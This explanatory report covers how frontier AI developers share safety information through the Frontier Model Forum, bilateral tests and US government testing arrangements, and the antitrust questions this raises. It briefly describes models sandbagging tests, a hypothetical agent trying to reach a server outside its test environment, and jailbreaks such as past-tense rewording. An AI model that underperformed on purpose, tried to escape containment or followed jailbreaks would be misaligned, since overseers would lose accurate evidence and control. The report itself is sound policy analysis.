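# How Frontier AI Developers and Governments Share Safety Information, and What Follows from So Few Taking Part

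## What safety information do AI developers hold, and who wants it?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. There are few of them, partly because training is so expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars and estimates that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A university cannot rebuild such a model to study its behavior, so most of what outsiders know about its dangers comes from the company that made it or the few organizations to which the company gives access.

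Safety information is what AI developers know about their models but have not made public: what a model can do that might cause serious harm, where its safeguards fail, what has gone wrong, and who is trying to attack it. Companies share it through channels such as testing agreements, industry forums and legally required reports. Rival companies, governments, researchers and the public have reasons to want different parts of it.

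### What a developer knows that outsiders do not

Before a release, a developer tests whether its model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks, or operate without human control. Some of these tests set the model tasks from weapons development and record how far it gets. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot repeat them because the public version of the model will usually refuse, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The developer can switch the refusals off. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can measure what the models are able to do.

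Users can get around a model's refusals with a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that the model answers what it should decline. Some jailbreaks are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. Academics found and published that one. Developers find others through red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model, and by watching what users try. They often know about a jailbreak before they have a fix for it.

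Developers also hold information about incidents and near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's own safety body, distinguishes events serious enough for a formal report from anomalies and near misses that are less serious but still warning signs. Near misses seldom become public, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose that during a test, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) tries to contact a server outside the test environment, and a network filter blocks it. Nobody is harmed and a reporting law might well not apply, but a rival about to run the same test would still want to know about it.

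Developers also learn who is attacking them. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. A company that catches an intruder going after its weights has evidence, such as the network addresses and tools the intruder used, that could help other companies the same group may attack next. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities* that developers face hackers working for foreign states but have only limited access to governments' classified intelligence about those hackers.

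Models that a company uses but has not released are the hardest for outsiders to see. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes growing reliance on such models for machine-learning engineering and AI research. For example, an unreleased model can write code to train its successor. Customers and journalists find faults in products on sale, but internal use produces no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, so a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about.

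Even so, developers may not understand their own models well. Models sometimes underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and good scores can hide bad behaviour. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. So although a developer's test results are better evidence than outsiders have, they are still not very good evidence. This is a reason to share them, because a second company, or a government tester with different methods, may catch what the first company missed.

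### The promise of 2023

The idea that companies should share this knowledge became an explicit promise on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the eight voluntary commitments recorded in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet described the second commitment generously, saying the companies would share information on managing AI risks across the industry and with governments, civil society and academia.

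The full text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, is more cautiously worded. Companies would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". The firmest obligation under that heading is to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards and best practices. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, but this wording does not require companies to exchange it. They would involve civil society and academia "as appropriate".

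Two other commitments in the same document encourage secrecy, or at least allow it. Under the third, companies guard unreleased weights like their most valuable trade secrets. The sixth promises public reports on capabilities and limitations, but only for significant new public releases, so it doesn't cover models kept inside the company. The reports need to include the results of dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that publishing them is responsible. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than the best models of that summer, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same issues took effect.

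### The parties

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Its founding statement, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), listed its tasks as advancing safety research, identifying best practices and sharing knowledge with policymakers, academics and others. By May 2026 the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they had been exchanging safety information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The discussion below is mainly about these six developers and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was not on the Forum's list of members.

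Governments set up their own institutions a few months after the promise. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institutes' design to Britain, which created a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around its international summit on AI safety. The British institute has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since 2025. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three were technical bodies focused on testing. None had regulatory powers, so they could ask a company for a model but not demand one. The paper already recorded a worry that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

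The American body, which is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported the plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

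According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

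The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, does some of the same technical work as UK AISI, but it is also a regulator that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. A company can therefore be expected to choose its words more carefully with the AI Office than with UK AISI, whose role is testing.

Independent evaluators work with both frontier developers and governments. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells red-teaming, model evaluation and security audits to both. Such evaluators are independent in the sense that they are outside the developer, but they may still depend on it for access and income. *AI Security Priorities*, whose lead authors include Irregular staff, discloses that several of its recommendations could enlarge the firm's market.

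### Rivals, governments and the public

In the same paper, Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security priorities using input from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Irregular helped design the method, which is a reason for some caution, although the disclosure does not list sharing among its examples of recommendations that match the firm's services. The ranking shows that insiders want more sharing, but it does not specify who should receive the information.

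A rival developer wants details it can use immediately, such as the wording of a new jailbreak or the signature of an attacker. Since rivals can read whatever a company publishes, only unpublished information counts as sharing between them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of how well companies kept the 2023 promise, uses this rule and checks separately whether companies share with each other, share with government, and join a forum.

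Governments need evidence to make decisions about national security, regulation and their own use of AI. They receive it in two ways, which the Frontier Model Forum wants to keep separate. Information sharing is voluntary, continuous and two-way, as when a company briefs officials on a worrying capability before anything has happened. Incident reporting goes only from company to authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and usually because a law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing can trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's own members would be subject to that duty, and a legislator might reply that companies should have the least discretion over events serious enough to require a report.

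The public gets the least detail and has the most varied uses for it, such as choosing products, checking companies' claims and pressing for laws. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes giving everyone high-level or redacted summaries, and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. This would keep dangerous details secure, but the public would have to rely on the regulator to notice misleading summaries.

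Sharing safety information with one audience may not inform the others. If a developer tells five competitors about a jailbreak and they all fix it, users are safer, but a parliamentary committee investigating the company has learned nothing from it.

### Why companies hold back

Some safety information is commercially valuable, because a full account of why a model behaves dangerously may reveal how the company trained it, what data it used or what it plans to release next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies can have legitimate reasons for withholding information about training data, such as protecting intellectual property, competitive position and security, but says that withholding it can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence which of these explains it.

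Other findings are dangerous because attackers can use them. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can follow it, and a detailed test result shows an attacker which model is worth the effort. This is a strong reason not to publish such findings before the flaw is fixed, but a much weaker reason not to share them with a government tester, or with a competitor whose model has the same flaw, as long as the recipient can keep them secret.

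The third obstacle would remain even with perfect secrecy. Suppose a developer discovers that a common training method weakens its safeguards. Reporting the weakness takes staff time and may bring a delayed release, questions from regulators, a lawsuit or bad press. Competitors who use the same method can then fix the weakness with little effort. Each company would like the others to report but would rather not go first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies this as a classic free-rider problem, in which no one has enough reason to make a contribution alone, even though everyone would benefit from it. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

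Developers also have a common interest in preventing each other's worst mistakes. The same paper compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in that one company's failure could turn the public against all of them and shrink the whole industry. But a company benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it contributed to it, so each is still tempted to stay quiet. By this reasoning, a legal requirement to share safety information could leave the companies themselves better off.

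Antitrust law is another concern in the United States, because competitors who exchange information can appear to be colluding. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggested that the White House's endorsement of sharing might help ease this concern. It remained in November 2025, when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposed an antitrust exemption for good-faith sharing, modelled on one Congress granted in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

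### Nodes, ties and concentration

Some terms from the study of networks help describe who shares information with whom. A node is a participant, such as a company, an agency or an evaluator. A tie is a link through which safety information can pass between two nodes. Central nodes have many ties or connect nodes that would otherwise have no contact, while peripheral nodes have few ties or none. For example, xAI gained a tie to the US government when it signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, but it had no ties to its rivals through the Forum.

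Drawing the network takes some judgement. If each of the Forum's six members deals directly with every other, there are 15 ties and no member is more central than the rest. If everything passes through the Forum's staff, there are only six ties, with the Forum at the centre. Ties also differ in what they carry, which may be an occasional briefing or a model with its safeguards removed.

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold the ties and the information. It depends on which actors are counted, since information may be spread quite evenly among the six members even though those six hold nearly all of it within the wider industry. Concentration also differs from market share and from counts of who builds what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China, but those percentages don't show which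 developers tell anyone else when a model goes wrong.

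## How do competing developers share safety information with one another?

Rival AI developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement. They also share it directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models. Both routes are voluntary, and companies using either must avoid violating antitrust law.

### The Forum's agreement

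All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement. Only members could take part at that stage, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in June 2026. In September, the newest members on the Forum's *Publications* page were still Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. xAI and all Chinese developers remain outside the Forum.

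According to its *Membership* page as of June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum required applicants to show that they could build or deploy frontier models at scale and that their safety reviews could delay or stop a release. Applicants also had to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions make members more likely to handle a rival's secrets responsibly, but they also exclude developers with weak safety practices, who may most need to hear about a new flaw.

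The agreement covers three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or make it malfunction, such as jailbreaks or training data that an attacker has tampered with. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and information about them includes who is behind them and what technical traces they leave. "Capabilities of concern" are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The Forum keeps this list narrow on purpose, so a chatbot that gives bad financial advice would seem to fall outside it.

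The Forum's agreement has no separate category for incidents. The Forum argues that near misses are best shared voluntarily, but a near miss would qualify under the agreement only if it revealed a flaw, an attacker or a dangerous capability. An AI agent's attempt to leave its test environment would probably qualify, but a release that went ahead because somebody skipped a safety check might not, even though other companies could learn from it.

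The Frontier Model Forum has not explained how a company submits information, who screens it, how fast it reaches other members, or whether every member receives everything. Its May 2026 brief does list nine permitted uses of the information, all tied to safety or security, including threat detection, model testing, safety research and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak may use it to generate training examples that teach its own model to refuse the same trick. It may not use what it learns to make the model more attractive to customers in other ways. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies respect this limit, and the Forum does not say what happens to a member that breaks it.

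The member companies also run the Frontier Model Forum, which manages the exchange. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one executive from each company, four of whom hold policy or public-affairs jobs. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which also has to pay for research and technical guidance.

### What the exchange has achieved

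Before the agreement, the Forum started cautiously, with trial briefings on work that members were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. It also helped notify researchers at the other companies. This tested whether the right people could reach each other, but not whether companies would share secrets.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by their agreement, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use prompts", questions that could come from a legitimate scientist or from someone planning an attack. Three months later, the Forum claimed in a brief that there had been "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

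Neither document gives the number of items shared, names a flaw that a company fixed because of a rival's warning, or mentions a delayed or changed release. The Forum's public statements are consistent with one company having supplied most of the material while the other five mostly read it.

Publishing the jailbreaks themselves would help attackers, but publishing a yearly count of shared items, or the average time between discovery and warning, would not. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private, but it has not published anything similar for its own exchange. The evidence supports the claim that members share real information and find at least some of it useful, but all of that evidence comes from a body the members fund and govern.

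The Forum intends to try sharing safety information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May 2026 it was still working on this, and by September it had listed no further progress report.

### Sharing information about model copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum about "adversarial distillation", a subject with obvious commercial value. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It is adversarial when an outsider does it in breach of the teacher model's terms of service. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in a February memo to Congress, and Anthropic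 had made similar accusations against three Chinese firms.

The report relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security institute, states that the companies announced a plan, which is more than the report supports.

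The companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate here. A copied model can undercut the original on price, and one person familiar with US officials' estimates told reporters that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Meserole made the safety argument to Congress that a copied model picks up the original's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases that model openly, anyone can use it for a cyberattack that the original would have refused to help with.

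The safety and commercial reasons are both real, but the commercial one would be enough by itself. OpenAI would want to stop DeepSeek from copying its models even if the copies were safe. Companies would show a safety motive more clearly if they tested suspected copies for dangerous capabilities and shared the results with each other, but the press accounts describe only efforts to detect the copying.

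Rivals also find it unusually easy to share information about copying, because the company that reports it is the victim and has no reason to be embarrassed, and they all lose money to the same outsiders. Their cooperation on copying is weak evidence of whether a company would voluntarily disclose that its own training method had weakened its safeguards.

### Direct exchange between two companies

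In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models and published a report, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes. The reports gave outsiders more to examine than the Forum's exchange has.

The main limit was that the companies tested only publicly released models, so customers were already using any model found to have a fault. Testing an unreleased model would let its developer fix faults before release, but would also show a competitor what was coming and perhaps when. Rivals also may not be neutral examiners. Each has a commercial reason to publicize the other's faults, but also a reason to go easy, because the other will soon report on its models.

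By September 2026 direct contact had become closer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quoted OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three were considering a self-regulatory organization like the one that oversees American brokers. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body would go beyond sharing information, because competitors would decide together how to develop and release their products.

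### When sharing becomes collusion

The Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, by Nicholas Felstead, examines what this means for AI developers.

To find that developers broke antitrust law by coordinating, a court must first find that they made an agreement. Anthropic would not be making an agreement if it decided on its own to delay a model, even if OpenAI then did the same. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as "per se" illegal, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Better products would count as a benefit, but making the world safer might not be enough to justify an agreement.

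Applying Felstead's analysis to AI safety gives roughly the following results. The examples of pauses come from a 2023 proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

| What the companies do | Likely treatment under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share incident reports or test each other's models | Unlikely to raise serious concerns |
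| Include release dates or pricing plans in what they share | Risky, because rivals could use them to coordinate |
| Agree on a minimum price for their safest models | Illegal, whatever the reason |
| Pause development individually, with no agreement | Little risk |
| Sign a contract to pause when one party's model fails a test | Considerable risk of being an illegal limit on output |
| Let a shared outside auditor trigger pauses at all of them | Still risky, but easier to defend under the rule of reason |
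| Pause because a law requires it | No violation |

Most of what the Forum's agreement covers resembles the top row. Felstead doubts that genuine safety cooperation breaks existing law, and thinks uncertainty about the law does more harm than the law itself. A company could be sued by the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys-general or private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust cases, so even a friendly administration can't rule out a lawsuit.

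The two federal agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one a few months later, when aicentral reviewed the dispute in *The “Safety” Cartel*. The old guidelines would have been of limited use anyway, because the leading AI developers working together would probably not have qualified for their "safety zones", which protected companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, or research projects with at least three independent rivals.

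Companies may be sharing less as a result, though the evidence is mixed. According to Legis1's summary of the June hearing, Meserole said antitrust constraints had prevented even basic industry conversations about countering distillation. That seems to conflict with the April report that three companies were already sharing information about distillation. In written testimony, Meserole was milder and asked for clearer guidance. One possible explanation is that companies were passing on signs of an attack but avoiding any discussion of a joint response, such as which customers to cut off.

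Developers could ask the Justice Department directly through its business review procedure, in which a company describes a plan and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Felstead suggests that AI developers had not tried this because the department might decline to answer and leave them worse off. In September 2026 the head of the department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also noted reports that the department was considering new guidance.

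### The existing exemption for cyber threats

Congress has already solved a similar problem for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. If Google found an intruder trying to steal its model weights, the Act would appear to protect Google when it shared the intruder's network addresses with Microsoft. The Act would offer much less protection for a warning that a model could explain how to make a pathogen, because such a warning doesn't involve an attack on a computer system.

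The Act's future was unsettled. In April 2026, FDD was urging Congress to explicitly cover AI companies' cooperation in a long-term reauthorization. Until Congress passes one, companies would be unwise to build a permanent exchange around this exemption.

The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But this assurance does not cover competitively sensitive information, and FDD points out that data on distillation could include large amounts of user data or information that companies use to set prices. The statement also does not settle whether companies may coordinate the timing of releases.

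### Proposed exemptions for AI risks

For AI risks, Felstead favours a draft exemption by the Law Reform Institute called the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. A more detailed text with nearly the same title reached the House in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about AI risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI.

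The proposal would require a company receiving information to have internal controls that keep the information from being used for other purposes. If someone sued, the company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The sharing clause would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The Attorney General or the FTC could ask a court to stop an exchange that either considered abusive.

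A second clause goes much further and would let competitors coordinate delays to the training or release of their models. They would have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing beforehand. But the amendment would exempt these notices from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay a model, or why.

The amendment also covers distillation when it creates a substantial risk of serious harm. Companies would not have to show this risk if the copying benefited a "covered nation" (a legal category that includes China) or an entity controlled by one. They could then use a safety exemption to protect their sales.

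Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill that would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Lawmakers had added it to an annual defense bill by mid-September 2026, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg, whose report was relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

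### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. He compared them to "moat digging", meaning that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep challengers out. This could happen, according to aicentral, because a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model also influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar doubts about the narrow waiver proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The largest companies are also linked by ownership, since Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

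Supporters of cooperation answer that companies in other industries, such as airlines, help each other on safety without forming a cartel. This argument is convincing for jailbreaks and attack data, because telling a competitor how to block an attack does not raise prices or keep anyone out of the market. But companies also need an antitrust exemption least for sharing this kind of information. Lehane said OpenAI did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, and Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. Clear guidance might be enough without an exemption, although it would not stop private lawsuits.

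Joint delays are a harder case for an exemption. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections only partly cover it. An exemption would help companies, since none of them wants to pause alone. But a joint pause also spares them all from competition while it lasts, whether or not the danger is real. The case for exempting delays therefore depends on outsiders being able to verify the danger, but Latta's amendment only requires the companies to describe it to the government.

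Latta's text would also let any two companies share information without including anyone else. Congress could limit the exemption to companies that warn every developer whose model has the same flaw. Smaller competitors would then have less reason to fear being shut out, but more people would know about each jailbreak before anyone had fixed it.

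## How does safety information reach the United States government?

The United States government learns about unreleased AI models mainly by testing models that developers lend it voluntarily. From 2024 developers did this under agreements with one testing centre in the Commerce Department. Since August 2026 they can also use a framework in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, decides which models need special handling. The government also wants developers to report incidents, and in October 2026 it began planning a new system for these reports.

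### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The institute announced the agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that they covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. The agreements gave the two companies a specific agency to share information with, whereas in 2023 they had promised only to "work toward" sharing it with governments.

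In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit directives from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre's main work changed little. But CAISI said the agreements would also give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". So officials can use a model lent for a safety test to compare American companies with foreign ones.

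Meta and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but do not appear in CAISI's announcement. Tom's Hardware overlooked them when it concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part.

Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 because it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still open in May. Anthropic may have found it easier to work with a civilian centre that had no part in the dispute.

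The centre's position was weak because it had no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing, but Congress had passed none of them by May 2026.

### What developers hand over and what they get back

A developer gives the centre access to a model before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't interfere with the tests. Testers would also need the ordinary version to find out how strong the safeguards are.

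Evaluators from other agencies may join these tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that the centre convenes. NIST lists the centre's partners as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. These partners help because an engineer who can ask a model thousands of questions may not be able to judge whether its answer about a pathogen would work. However, involving more agencies also means that more people handle a company's secrets.

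The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can check a model's answers against secret information that they could not use in an ordinary test, such as how a foreign state breaks into networks. But the developer's own engineers may not be allowed to see the full results unless they have security clearances.

After a test, CAISI can share its findings with the developer, but it cannot stop a release, so the developer decides what to do about them. CAISI credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements".

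By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. If the count began with the 2024 agreements, this is about two a month. The total combines tests before and after release, and CAISI did not say how many tests found a serious problem or led a company to change its model. Government testers were clearly using their access regularly, but the total is only weak evidence that models became safer.

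### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump created a second route with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the secretaries of the Treasury, war (the administration's name for defense) and homeland security 60 days to set up a testing process. The secretary of war was to act through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They only had to consult the Commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. A draft from May did not require that consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

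A company whose new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies then use a classified benchmarking process to measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" against a threshold. The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department. The list of officials to consult includes no one from the Commerce Department.

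Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well on the test, and for attackers to learn which abilities worry the government most. But it also means a company cannot work out for itself whether its model is over the threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to assess their models' cyber capabilities themselves and to consider which staff will need clearances.

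The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The government could still test such a model under the centre's agreements.

If the NSA designates the model, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which could be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer three days. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and according to BGR, some industry officials wanted 14. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also reported the cut from 90.

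Section 3 of the order has no procedure for a bad test result. If testers found something alarming on the 29th day, they could warn the company, but the order would not allow them to block the release.

**Confidentiality.** The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Companies have good reasons to want these requirements, because thieves could steal a model from a government computer that holds a copy, and an official who later joins a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them. However, under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose model leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

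**Trusted partners.** The company and the government then choose together which partners get the model early. Early access is meant to help defenders, so that a bank, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals could use it. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples of such operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not set criteria for choosing partners or specify who decides if the company and the government disagree.

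Section 2 also gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators, whose participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found, and help decide which to fix first. The information it handles is mostly about ordinary software. For instance, if two developers' models found the same flaw in a hospital's records system, the clearinghouse could confirm it once and help distribute a single fix.

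Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A company can therefore skip the process without breaking the order. This provision applies only to section 3, so it would not stop Congress from passing a law that requires licences.

Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalties, but warn that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners.

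### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) called the text the current draft, so "complete" may not have meant final. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the participants and reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

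The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so most of what follows comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios or Fortune. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". These criteria also differ from those in the order, which bases designation on cyber capabilities alone. The sources may have simplified the definition, or the framework may be broader than the order.

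The same sources said the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but the company has little time to fix anything that requires retraining. An earlier version would leave more time for fixes, but its test results might no longer apply after further training.

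Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean that the developer's own staff would have limited use of the model while the government reviewed it. If so, the rule could matter a great deal, because it would restrict internal deployment, which outsiders can rarely observe. But Axios mentioned the limit alongside secure storage and access logs, so it might apply only to government employees.

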